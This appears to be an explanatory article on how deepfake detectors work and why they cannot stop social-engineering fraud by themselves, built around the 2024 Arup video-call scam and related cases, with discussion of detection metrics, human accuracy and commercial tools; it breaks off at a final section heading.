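# Deepfake detectors and social engineering: why detecting manipulated media is not enough

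## How deepfake detectors work and what social engineering exploits

A deepfake is video, image or sound that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The word probably comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who posted face-swapped videos in 2017. The tools can now be used in live calls as well as recorded clips, and criminals have used them to pose as executives and job applicants. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million to a fraud of this kind. Researchers have built a great deal of software to recognise deepfakes. Whether it can stop these frauds depends on what it measures and what the fraudster relies on, which overlap less than one might expect.

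### From a clip to a label

A media-forensic detector examines the pixels or the sound wave and scores how likely the media is to be synthetic. It looks for artifacts, which are measurable traces left by synthesis or editing, such as a seam around a swapped face or a flicker between frames. The score does not take into account who is calling or what they want.

This outline of how detectors process video roughly follows *SynthForensics* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic videos of people. Software samples frames from the clip, finds the face in each one, straightens and crops it, and resizes the crop to a standard shape. A neural network converts each crop into features, which are long lists of numbers summarising patterns in the picture. Training has tuned these features so that they tend to differ between real and fake faces. The network uses them to compute a score, usually between 0 and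 1. Some detectors score every frame separately and take the average, while others process the whole sequence at once and produce a single score.

A detector's input can be surprisingly small. The general video model in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which describes a system built for regular updating, takes eight-frame clips at 384 by 384 pixels. A separate model for videos of people first crops the picture to the face plus a margin, or to the centre if it finds no face.

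Speech detectors work the same way, but they analyze a waveform instead of frames. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) describes one function that turns the waveform into a score and a second that compares the score with a threshold to label the speech "real" or "fake". In that paper a high score means that the speech is probably real, whereas in *SynthForensics* it means that the video is probably synthetic, so anyone comparing results has to check what a high score means in each paper.

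Someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system flags a clip as suspicious, because the network does not determine it. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the clip is fake. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, scores matched the actual frequency of fakes reasonably well on clean material, but much less well after heavy manipulation and recompression.

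### Two error rates and one summary number

Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of fake clips it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine clips it flags.

In an invented example, a detector scores five fake clips and five genuine ones, giving higher scores to clips it rates as more likely fake. The fakes score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35. The genuine clips score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The genuine clip at 0.70 looks suspicious, perhaps because of bad lighting, and the fake at 0.35 is fairly convincing. Moving the threshold changes the results as follows.

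| Flag clips scoring above | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

No threshold catches every fake without also flagging a genuine clip. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Most papers on video detection report the area under this curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* (2026) notes that 0.5 typically means random guessing.

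An easier way to get the same number is to pair each fake with each genuine clip and count how often the fake scores higher. The ten clips make 25 pairs, and the fake scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. This means a randomly chosen fake has an 88% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen genuine clip. Work on speech more often uses the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine clips. In the example, that threshold is 0.50 and the equal error rate is 20%.

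AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is less helpful for judging how a detector will perform in use, because a finance department, for example, has to run its detector at one threshold and accept the error rates there. AUC also stays the same whether fakes make up half of all calls or one in a hundred thousand, although there would be far more false alarms per attack in the second case.

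### What the fraudster relies on

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into handing over money, access or information. The narrowest definition of the term in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. A wider definition, from NIST's digital identity guidelines, includes unauthorised access and fraud, so it fits payment scams.

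The most relevant form of social engineering here is business email compromise, in which a message that seems to come from an executive, colleague or supplier asks for a payment. The name is out of date. The FBI's public warning *Business Email Compromise* (2024) still described the typical case as a criminal taking over a legitimate email account, but the definition in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also covers compromised phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

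That annual report counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more. Just 135 of those complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million.

The figure of 135 is certainly too low, because the centre applies its AI label only where the information reported refers to AI, and a victim who never learned that a voice was cloned has no reason to bring it up. Still, the undercount would have to be about ninetyfold before AI featured in half of the complaints. The label also covers emails that a chatbot wrote, which contain no face or voice for a media-forensic detector to examine. So it seems likely that most business email compromise still gets by without a deepfake, and a very simple message shows how it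 can. Suppose that Dana works in accounts, that Martin is the chief executive, and that Dana's phone shows this text:

> Hi Dana, it's Martin. I'm in a board meeting and can't take calls.
>
> I need a supplier paid before 4 today. Text me back and I'll send the details.

Real scams read much like this. In the sample message in the Better Business Bureau's *That's not your boss texting*, the supposed boss claims to be stuck on a conference call. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns of texts, emails and calls in which a supposed boss asks for an "urgent favor", usually gift cards. Security researcher Matthew Canham's *Deepfake Social Engineering* describes a nearly fixed script for the gift-card version, in which the scammer asks whether the target is free, gives an excuse for not using email, then makes the request. Based on the exchanges Canham reviewed, bots appear to send the opening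 lines, with a human taking over once the target has replied a few times.

Dana's text relies on two things. One is authority, the sender's apparent right to give the order. Stajano and Wilson (2009), a computer scientist and a performer who staged scams on the public for a television series, use the term "social compliance principle" for the weakness this exploits, which is that society trains people not to question authority. A stranger who demands money will rarely get it. It is much easier to pose as someone the target already obeys out of habit. They also cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to support this point.

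In one scam they describe, a woman poses as a courier and brings a parcel to a small shop while the manager is out. She asks the assistant to phone the manager, then takes the handset and asks whether he wants the parcel. He says yes and hangs up. She keeps talking, pretending that he has also agreed to a £60 delivery charge, and the assistant pays her from the till. Fraudsters played the same trick on a butcher's shop belonging to a friend of the pair. Because the manager on the phone was real, a deepfake detector on that line would have correctly labelled his voice genuine.

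Stajano and Wilson also mention services that let the sender of a text choose which number it appears to come from. The recipient's phone matches the number to its address book and displays the name saved there. Dana's text could therefore arrive under Martin's name without any synthetic media.

Social engineering also exploits urgency, a real or invented shortage of time. The four o'clock deadline gives Dana less time to check and a reason to skip the usual procedure, while the board meeting explains in advance why Martin won't pick up if Dana rings. Urgency also affects attention. Stajano and Wilson argue that people absorbed in a task lose sight of protecting themselves, and Dana's task this afternoon is to get a supplier paid.

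Urgency does not always make a fraudulent request more persuasive. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that authority, urgency and financial appeals can all raise compliance, but that the effects vary between populations and workplaces. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants commented on targeted phishing emails written by a language model. Of the comments that judged urgency or pressure either positively or negatively, 52.4% were positive. One reader found a 48-hour deadline realistic, while another thought the push to act was "quite off". People's opinions of an email may differ from how they would respond to it at work with a superior waiting. But the mixed reactions are consistent with office life, where real chief executives also send abrupt messages with deadlines. Neither authority nor urgency is enough to mark a message as fraudulent, and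 employees who challenged every urgent request from a superior would struggle to get their work done.

### Recognising the fake and preventing the harm

Now suppose that the fraudster does use a deepfake, phoning Dana with a clone of Martin's voice, and that the company has a detector running on the line. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) separates two questions that people often treat as one: whether the detector will recognise this particular clone over this particular phone connection (external validity), and whether, if it does, the money will stay in the account (consequential validity).

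External validity is the share of the problem that lies between the test set and the phone line: does a detector's benchmark result hold for the media and channels it meets in use? The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a specific dataset and a specific problem. Any larger conclusion needs extra assumptions, and they write the relation as a small formula:

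$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here *M(F)* is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* stands for the assumptions, and *I* is the conclusion that someone wants to draw. Even the modest conclusion that a model will do as well on new examples of the same kind needs some support. It is justified if the test data are plentiful, independent of the model, and sampled independently from one unchanging source. A call made with a new voice generator and compressed by a phone network does not come from the source that supplied the benchmark.

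A detector's performance can drop severely on newer fakes. *PulseGuard* (2026) reran a published detector that had scored an AUC of 0.999 on an older set of face swaps. On newer talking-face fakes, the detector scored 0.576, partly because its face finder handled turned heads poorly.

Consequential validity concerns what happens after a correct label. A person or system has to act on the label before the decision point, the moment when Dana can complete the payment. Ho and colleagues list several ways this can fail: the intervention comes too late, it doesn't trigger a check, or the recipient carries on regardless. If Dana pays on Wednesday and the security team identifies the call as synthetic on Thursday, the label is correct but the company has already lost the money.

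The term has a broader meaning elsewhere. The psychologist Samuel Messick proposed in 1987 that the consequences of a measurement should count towards its validity. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, accordingly extends the term to every social, ethical and cultural effect of measuring something, intended or not. Ho and colleagues use it only for whether correct detection leads to the harm being prevented, and this narrower sense is the useful one for judging detectors used against fraud.

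Improving a detector's external validity does not necessarily improve its consequential validity. More varied training data might help a detector recognise the clone of Martin's voice, but it would not help if the warning appeared after the transfer. A hypothetical perfect detector, which correctly classifies every clip or call as synthetic or not, would close the external gap completely. The thesis examined here is that a gap would remain, because some frauds contain no synthetic media and others could succeed despite a correct label.

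Ho and colleagues defend the second half of that thesis with a conceptual argument, but they have not measured how often a correct warning fails. That rate matters because, if it is low, better detectors would still be the best place to spend the money.

Supporters of three approaches disagree about where the main effort should go, though a company can combine them. Supporters of better detection hold that detectors can keep up with new fakes if developers keep retraining them on fresh examples. Supporters of interaction analysis, including Ho and colleagues, would also look for deception in what the caller says and asks for, which is possible even when the face and voice are flawless. Supporters of verification and payment controls would have Dana confirm the request through a separate channel that the caller did not supply, and would require a second person to approve any large transfer.

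## The Arup fraud of 2024

London-based Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in January 2024, when a finance employee in its Hong Kong office sent the money to fraudsters after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Hong Kong police told reporters about the case on 4 February without naming the company. Arup confirmed on 17 May that it was the victim, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

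The main official account of the fraud is one paragraph in *LCQ9*, a written reply from Hong Kong's Secretary for Security to a legislator on 26 June 2024. No trial has been held so far, so the rest of the public record consists of press reports of police briefings and a few statements from Arup.

### From the first message to the last transfer

The employee received the first message in mid-January, according to Kong in *‘Everyone looked real’*. It seemed to come from the chief financial officer at the British head office and concerned a secret transaction. The government describes a phishing email inviting the employee to a group video conference. The Macau Judiciary Police's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* (2024) mentions an SMS instead, and *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) mentions both an email and social media messages. Whichever account is right, the approach was made in text,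 with no reported synthetic media. The fraudster relied on authority and secrecy. A finance chief can order a payment, and a confidential deal gives an employee a reason not to ask colleagues about it.

The employee suspected phishing. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* links the suspicion to the message's mention of a confidential transaction, so the secrecy seems to have put the employee on guard at first.

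The video call changed the employee's mind. The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports that four to six other people seemed to be taking part, and that the employee recognised staff from the head office's finance department. The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, then ended it abruptly. The Star's *HK firm scammed of RM120mil after employee duped by video call* (2024) reports that, according to the police, seeing these apparent colleagues overcame the employee's doubts. Baron Chan, the acting senior superintendent who briefed reporters, also told the public broadcaster RTHK (2024) that the employee paid because the people on the call "looked like the real people".

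This is the only step at which Arup and the police both confirm that synthetic media was used. Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong* quotes a company statement that "fake voices and images were used".

According to the government, the fraudster then left the meeting on a pretext and went back to text, giving further payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, over about a week by most reports. The transfers averaged HK$13.3 million, and the employee could have stopped before each one. The messages still relied on the finance chief's authority, but they no longer had to establish it, because the employee believed they came from someone already seen and heard on the call.

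The employee discovered the fraud by contacting the real head office. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to an Agence France-Presse story in Hong Kong Free Press.

### A meeting that was probably a recording

Police believed that the fraudsters had made the whole conference in advance, using video clips and voices they had found online. The Hong Kong government said that "there was actually no interaction between the informant and the fraudster". Chan had already told reporters in February that the videos were recorded beforehand, with no dialogue between the people on screen and the employee.

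Many later accounts leave this out. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) describes a call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other staff but does not mention a recording. The World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’*, an interview with Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, introduces the case as an employee "talking to" deepfakes. *Deepfake video scams prompt police warning* (Yang, 2024) says the employee "interacted" with apparent executives, then describes pre-recorded voices and participants who only issued directives. The police described something much less demanding than what these articles may suggest, which is that impostors wore colleagues' faces live and answered whatever the employee asked.

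If the meeting was a recording, it could not respond to unexpected questions, so the fraudsters had to keep the employee from asking any. The Standard reports that they posed as busy senior executives to make the employee reluctant to interrupt. Ending the meeting abruptly also prevented discussion. The employee did give a brief self-introduction, but this doesn't contradict the police account, since a recording can include a request for an introduction followed by a pause. If the employee had felt free to interrupt a chief financial officer, the fraudsters would have needed a deepfake that could hold a conversation.

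The police finding is still an unproven belief. The government wrote that police reached it "after investigation" but did not describe the evidence. Even if it is correct, the operation did not run entirely by itself, since someone had to get the employee into the meeting and send the payment instructions afterwards.

It is also unclear how much of the video image was AI-generated. Chan told RTHK he believed that the fraudster had downloaded videos and then used AI to add fake voices. The South China Morning Post's *Beware sophisticated deepfake scams* quotes him describing software that could "imitate the voice of their targets reading from a script". Arup, however, spoke of fake images too, and Yang describes real faces superimposed on other footage. If the fraudsters had mostly put cloned speech over genuine video, a media-forensic detector that examined only faces would have had much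 less manipulation to find.

### Where the accounts conflict

At the February briefing Chan said that "everyone you see is fake", and the usual police account since then has been that the employee was the only real person on the call. The government's June reply mentions clips and voices of only the impersonated officer, though it also calls the meeting a group conference. The World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* likewise refers to one cloned senior manager. Neither source rules out other fakes.

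In a second report in The Standard, police said that other employees of the company had also received instructions to attend the call. If any of them did, at least one other person on the call was real. Police have not publicly clarified whether any of them attended.

The number of people deceived is also uncertain. Police told reporters that the fraudsters had approached two or three employees in the same way, according to The Star, but gave no details of those encounters. The Standard says colleagues were "taken in" too. Greig speaks of "people" who believed they were carrying out genuine transactions, which may mean several employees or loosely refer to one. The government mentions only one informant.

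The fraudsters reportedly also made one-on-one video calls, which may have included live deepfakes. The Standard reports that the fake finance chief contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and individual video conferences. Newser's *Only One Person on Costly Video Call Wasn't a Deepfake*, citing the South China Morning Post, quotes Chan as saying that the fraudsters used such calls to keep in touch with the employee who paid. The government's reply does not mention them. If they took place, the employee saw synthetic media more than once. The finding of "no interaction" applies to the group meeting and does not establish what happened in the individual calls.

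Reports of the timing differ by about a week. The Star reports that the employee realised the truth one week after the first message. Prakash also gives a week, but from the first contact to the start of the company's inquiry. The Standard reports that the employee spent a week making the transfers and contacted head office a week later. A first message in mid-January and a police report on 29 January would fit The Standard's account, but they would also fit an earlier discovery followed by some days of internal enquiries. The longer timeline would have given the fraudsters another week to move the money, whereas on the shorter one the employee caught the fraud almost as soon as the last transfer had gone.

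Some retellings differ even more from the police account. *Arup Deepfake*, published by the security company PurpleSec, puts all 15 transfers on a single day. Neither the police nor Arup has said anything to support the claim that a reconciliation of the books weeks later exposed the fraud. The reports that explain the discovery attribute it to contact with head office.

The most important gap in the public account concerns Arup's payment process. The government says that the employee "gave authorisation" for the transfers, which leaves open whether anyone else had to approve them. Arup's published statements do not mention an approval limit, a second signatory or any bank query about the payments. Without those facts, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the fraudsters got round Arup's controls or whether the company had few controls in place.

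### Why it worked, according to the police and Arup

According to The Standard, Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, said fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them. He said they then claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their instructions, so the victim never asks for clarification. This explanation has little to do with image quality. Chan was describing how such fraudsters tend to behave, but his description closely matches the Arup meeting.

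Earlier scams of this type had involved one-on-one calls, and Baron Chan warned that people now had to be careful even in meetings with many participants. Until then, at least in Hong Kong, a large number of participants had been a reasonable sign that a call was genuine.

Greig called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". He told the World Economic Forum that it was not a cyberattack in the purest sense, because the criminals had not compromised any of Arup's systems or affected its data. In his view, people have always deceived each other for gain, and the technology has given them a new way to do it. He also said that people depend heavily on what they see and hear, and that deepfakes exploit this. Out of curiosity, he tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing, but he was surprised at how far he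 had got.

His phrase fits the fraud well, since it began and ended in text and depended throughout on the employee following instructions. It also suits a company that wants to reassure clients about its systems, and it does not address payment controls. The word "enhanced" should not be read as minor, because the employee doubted the message but believed the call. On the police's account, then, the deepfake saved an attempt that was close to failing. A detector therefore had its clearest chance to help during the group call, although even a perfect one might not have stopped the payments.

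### The case of May 2024

A similar but smaller fraud began on 20 May 2024, the Monday after Arup confirmed that it was the victim of the first. An employee of another multinational company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer of its British head office. 洪 notes in *防騙講座*, a set of police anti-fraud slides, that the account used the officer's profile picture. Anyone can copy such a picture, so the first step again required no deepfake.

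A video conference of nearly 30 minutes followed. According to Lo's *Hong Kong employee tricked into paying out HK$4 million after video call*, the fake boss told the employee to send almost HK$4 million, supposedly to fund a new branch. She paid the same day. Lo's source dates the call to 21 May, the day after the message. The police described several receiving accounts, but the government's reply mentions only one. The employee realised it was a scam when she checked for herself after the money had gone.

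Police believed that the fraudster had altered public videos with deepfake technology and played the result during the conference. That sounds like the Arup method, but the government did not say, as it had about Arup, that there was "no interaction". Half an hour is a long time for an employee to watch a recording without any conversation. She may have done so, or the fraudster may have responded to her in a way the government's summary omits.

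Nobody has reported whether she had heard about Arup, but the police had been warning the public about fake video meetings for more than three months by then, and a very similar approach still worked.

Hong Kong police began keeping separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. The third was an earlier scheme in which a syndicate used face-swapping to apply for loans worth HK$200,000. There were 13,097 reports of online fraud in the first five months of 2024, with losses of HK$2.2 billion, up from HK$1.61 billion a year earlier. A police insider told Lo that the two deepfake scams explained part of the rise. If the totals include both, the scams account for about a third of it.

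### The investigation since then

In June 2024 the Hong Kong government said both cases were still under investigation. Its next update, *LCQ21* of December 2024, counted three deepfake frauds between January and November that year. It reported a breakthrough only in the most recent, a romance and cryptocurrency operation discovered in October, with 27 arrests. The government's *LCQ11* of July 2026 covered AI-generated content in general and contained no news of Arup. By early December 2026 there was still no public report of an arrest, a charge or any recovered money in the Arup case. PurpleSec states that Arup had recovered nothing by early 2025, but neither Arup nor the police has confirmed this.

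Faster discovery limited the loss in a smaller fraud in the mainland Chinese city of Xi'an. Yang reports that a finance employee there sent 1.86 million yuan after a video call with a fake boss, then phoned the real boss once the transfer had gone through. Police and banks froze the payment in time to save 1.56 million yuan, or 84% of it.

US prosecutors have since charged three people in a larger case, accusing them of posing as executives and lawyers (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). The reported victims include a Missouri hospital system and a British technology company that lost about $11.5 million, according to Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*. Heaton does not list Arup among the victims, and nobody has publicly connected the defendants with its loss. None of the three has been convicted on these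 charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the accusations. In the alleged scheme, a fake chief executive phoned about a confidential deal, and a fake lawyer then called with the bank details. Heaton argues that the second call was meant to stop anyone checking the first, much as the familiar faces on the Arup call settled the employee's doubts about the email.

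## The case for relying on better detectors

Supporters of better detection focus on the moment when the video call overcame the Arup employee's doubts. If software had flagged the faces or voices as synthetic, the fraudsters would have lost what persuaded the employee.

In *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*, Ben Colman, who runs Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, bases his case on the Arup fraud. He calls the ability to detect dangerous AI "no longer optional; it's existential". His version of the fraud includes a "thorough discussion" with the fake colleagues, which contradicts the police account, but his argument doesn't depend on that discussion because a detector could also have examined a recording of cloned voices.

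### Why a synthetic executive is such a strong clue

A synthetic voice is a much better sign of fraud than authority or urgency. Martin may often phone Dana in a hurry, but he has very little reason to use an artificial copy of his own voice.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the difference can be:

$$\text{odds of fraud afterwards} = \text{odds beforehand} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{fraud})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

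Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand calls claiming to come from Martin is fraudulent. If 90% of the fraudulent calls and 30% of the genuine ones are urgent, urgency triples the odds of fraud, but the probability is still only about 0.3%. Now suppose that half of the fraudulent calls use a cloned voice, compared with one in 10,000 genuine calls. Learning that the voice is synthetic multiplies the odds by 5,000 and raises the probability of fraud from 0.1% to about 83%.

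This calculation assumes we know the voice is synthetic. A detector's alarm is weaker evidence, because detectors also flag some genuine voices. The argument also depends on who the caller claims to be, since plenty of synthetic media is harmless. Zoom (2026), for example, announced deepfake alerts for its meetings together with lifelike avatars that copy a user's expressions and lip movements. A company could keep synthetic media a strong sign of fraud at almost no cost by forbidding its executives to use an avatar or a synthetic voice when they ask for a payment.

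### How well people spot fakes

Colman's estimate that people spot deepfakes with 55–60% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, is about right for still pictures of faces. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. Participants did better on real faces than on fakes, so they tended to err by accepting fakes as real, which helps fraudsters. In experiments that tried to improve people's performance, accuracy reached 62.2%. Results varied a great deal between studies, though, so the average is a poor guide to how one employee would do with one particular fake.

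People's record at detecting fake video and audio is more mixed. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) summarizes earlier work. Some studies of talking-head videos found people only slightly better than chance, but a large study of fabricated political speeches found accuracy of 80% or more. Three studies of synthetic speech reported 70%, 73% and 80%. Those results would weaken the case for software if they still held, but none of the three speech studies used state-of-the-art commercial cloning.

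Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers with an instant service from ElevenLabs, using only two short recordings of each person. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The median listener gave that answer on only 11% of trials with two similar-sounding strangers, so listeners were not simply saying yes to every pair.

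Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* likewise found that listeners were consistently biased towards labelling clones as human.

For Dana, the identity result matters more than the second one, because the fraudster needs her to believe she is hearing Martin. The listeners in that experiment were judging strangers, and Dana's familiarity with Martin's voice may help her. But they only had to listen, while Dana is also trying to get a supplier paid, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse when their attention is elsewhere.

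The clips were also short, averaging about five seconds. Listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, so the paper suggests using open-ended questions to keep a suspected fake caller talking. This is sensible advice for someone who already has doubts and feels free to ask questions, but at Arup the supposed finance chief ended the meeting before anyone could ask any.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the opening seconds of scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes. AI voices read half of the clips and two hired speakers read the rest. Participants labelled only 37.5% of the clips correctly, but the paper also reports that their ability to tell the two kinds apart was close to zero. With equal numbers of each, that should produce a score near 50%. The study also had few participants and used stock voices instead of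 clones of real people, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The reasons participants gave are more informative, because they listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also had.

Brief training barely improved people's ability to tell human voices from AI ones in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The 30 Mandarin speakers in the study listened for about 12 minutes to voices labelled "human" or "AI". After training, however, electrical recordings from the scalp showed that their brains responded differently to the two kinds of speech. A longer course that taught staff to use this difference might therefore work, but few finance departments would find the time for one.

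In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) report a similar gap between hearing something and acting on it. They asked 47 people to mark any passages in a set of recordings that sounded artificial. The listeners marked just 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, yet rated those same recordings lower for qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. Erscoi and Kinnunen conclude that someone may feel a voice is off and still comply.

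### Running software on every call

This is the strongest argument for software. Yang and colleagues also measured how the loudness of their recordings rose and fell over time, and this fairly simple analysis showed differences between the human and AI speech that listeners had failed to use. They tested only one voice generator and compared averages over 198 sentences per type of speech, which is easier than judging a single call. Even so, a detector can turn such differences into a visible warning.

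A media-forensic detector that runs by default also checks calls that nobody finds suspicious. An employee who sees familiar faces or a senior title may not scrutinise the call, but the detector computes its score regardless of who seems to be speaking or how busy the employee is.

A detector's score is only useful if it arrives in time. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes, social engineering create potent elixir for fraud* quotes Reality Defender as saying that detection "must happen in real time, during the interaction itself". Barrington and colleagues agree that forensic techniques make some of these distinctions better than people do, but the techniques typically work after the event. Running them during calls means monitoring private conversations, and the software would need to be extremely accurate to avoid false alarms and a false sense of security. Barrington and colleagues still conclude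 that better detection technology will become essential against phone fraud.

### Making fraud more expensive

A detector that misses some fakes may still deter criminals. Alex Lisle, Reality Defender's chief technology officer, said in a webinar covered by Biometric Update that most cybercriminals lack the computing power for flawless deepfakes. They mostly use commercial-grade models good enough to fool a human. If a fake also has to get past software, the criminal needs better tools or more attempts. Colman adds that vendors should keep retraining their detectors on new threats, which would force criminals to keep updating their methods.

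A simple model shows when this would work. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds without a detector, *d* the share of otherwise successful attempts that detection stops, *G* the money gained from a success and *c* the cost of an attempt. Fraud pays as long as

$$p(1-d)G > c$$

Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds and brings in $123,000, the average loss per business email compromise complaint to the FBI in 2025. The average return is then $1,230 per attempt. A detector that stops 90% of the successes cuts this to $123, so a criminal who spends $300 on each attempt would lose money by continuing. If a success instead brings in $25.6 million, the amount Arup lost, the average return with the same detector is $25,600 per attempt, and the criminal could spend much more on preparation and still profit.

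So the cost argument is much stronger for cheap, bulk frauds than for a carefully planned attack on a large company. The argument also assumes that *c* stays high, but at the same webinar, Catherine Ordun of the consultancy Booz Allen said that a graphics card that once cost her $1,200 now sells for $400. A fraudster who finds deepfakes too expensive can also go back to plain text messages.

### Where companies and banks use detectors in 2026

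Companies can now buy deepfake detectors for the meeting software their staff already use. The voice-security firm Pindrop sells Pulse for Meetings, which works with Zoom, Webex and Microsoft Teams, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop makes Pulse for Meetings deepfake detection tool generally available*. Biometric Update's *GetReal Security broadens its real-time deepfake umbrella to Teams and Webex* reports that GetReal Security has a competing product for those two platforms, which the company says can expose an impostor within seconds. Sensity-AI's *Sensity Deepfake Detection* is a plug-in for Teams.

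How a detector gets into a meeting can matter as much as its accuracy. Millares (2026), in *Polygraf AI Meeting Guard Detects Deepfakes in Video Calls*, describes a tool launched in July that joins the call as a visible participant. In a fraud like Arup's, where the criminals send the invitation, they could presumably refuse to let it in. Zoom designed its alerts, which it planned to release by April 2026, to follow the user, so they also cover meetings hosted by someone outside the company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the warning appears as a badge on the suspicious speaker's image, so the employee sees it next to the face giving the instructions.

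Vendors' accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Pindrop advertises 99% accuracy on audio deepfakes with under 1% false positives, but bases this on a 2023 study, and voice generators have changed a great deal since then. Colman, who sells detectors, cites 94–96% accuracy "under optimal conditions" for systems that analyse voice, video and behaviour together, but also admits that leading detectors lose 45–50% of their accuracy on real-world deepfakes. *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026) reports Pindrop's finding that 93% of business leaders fear they are unprepared, which is evidence of demand for detectors but not of their effectiveness.

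Call-centre impostors usually pose as customers to deceive the agent who answers. Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service* reports that Zoom is adding two Pindrop products to its call-centre platform, one that authenticates the caller's voice and one that analyses the risk of the call. The combination makes sense because voice authentication can catch a human impostor who uses no synthetic speech.

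Banks face a similar problem when customers prove their identity through an app. A criminal can show the camera a fake face, or tamper with the phone so that the app receives a prepared video instead of the camera picture (video injection). The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, now expects them to prepare for such attacks. Its circular *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025), issued on 25 August with immediate effect, added "Deepfake detection" to three existing measures: "Authenticate In-App", "Bye to unused functions" and "Cancel suspicious payments".

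The circular tells banks to review a list of good practices and act on the relevant ones, but it does not require every bank to install a detector. HKMA's *Good Practices for Countering Deepfake Attacks* (2025), which contains the list, includes securing the link between app and camera and having customers perform randomly chosen actions to show that they are live. It strongly encourages software that compares faces and analyses backgrounds, which could presumably reveal the same face or room in several applications. Staff who review cases by hand should also be trained.

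These measures protect a bank from someone pretending to be a customer. They would have done little to protect Arup, where a real employee authorised the payments. Of the circular's four headings, "Cancel suspicious payments" comes closest to addressing that kind of fraud.

### Attacks that detectors reportedly stopped

In the same circular, the HKMA reports that banks which adopted detection tools and related good practices improved their ability to detect sophisticated, real-time deepfake attacks "by more than 95% in number". Banks shared the cases they identified with the police, which helped investigations and gave early notice of new tactics.

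The percentage most likely means that the number of attacks the banks detected almost doubled. It is not a detection rate, which would require knowing how many attacks got through. Such a rise could also partly reflect an increase in attacks. The HKMA bases the figure on its regular contact with banks and does not report the number of cases, the money saved or how many genuine customers were turned away. Since the banks changed other practices at the same time, nobody can tell from this figure how much the detectors contributed.

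Colman's main example of a foiled attack on a company doesn't involve a detector. Fraudsters phoned a Ferrari executive using a clone of chief executive Benedetto Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The call ended after the executive asked a question that only Vigna could answer.

### Detection as one layer

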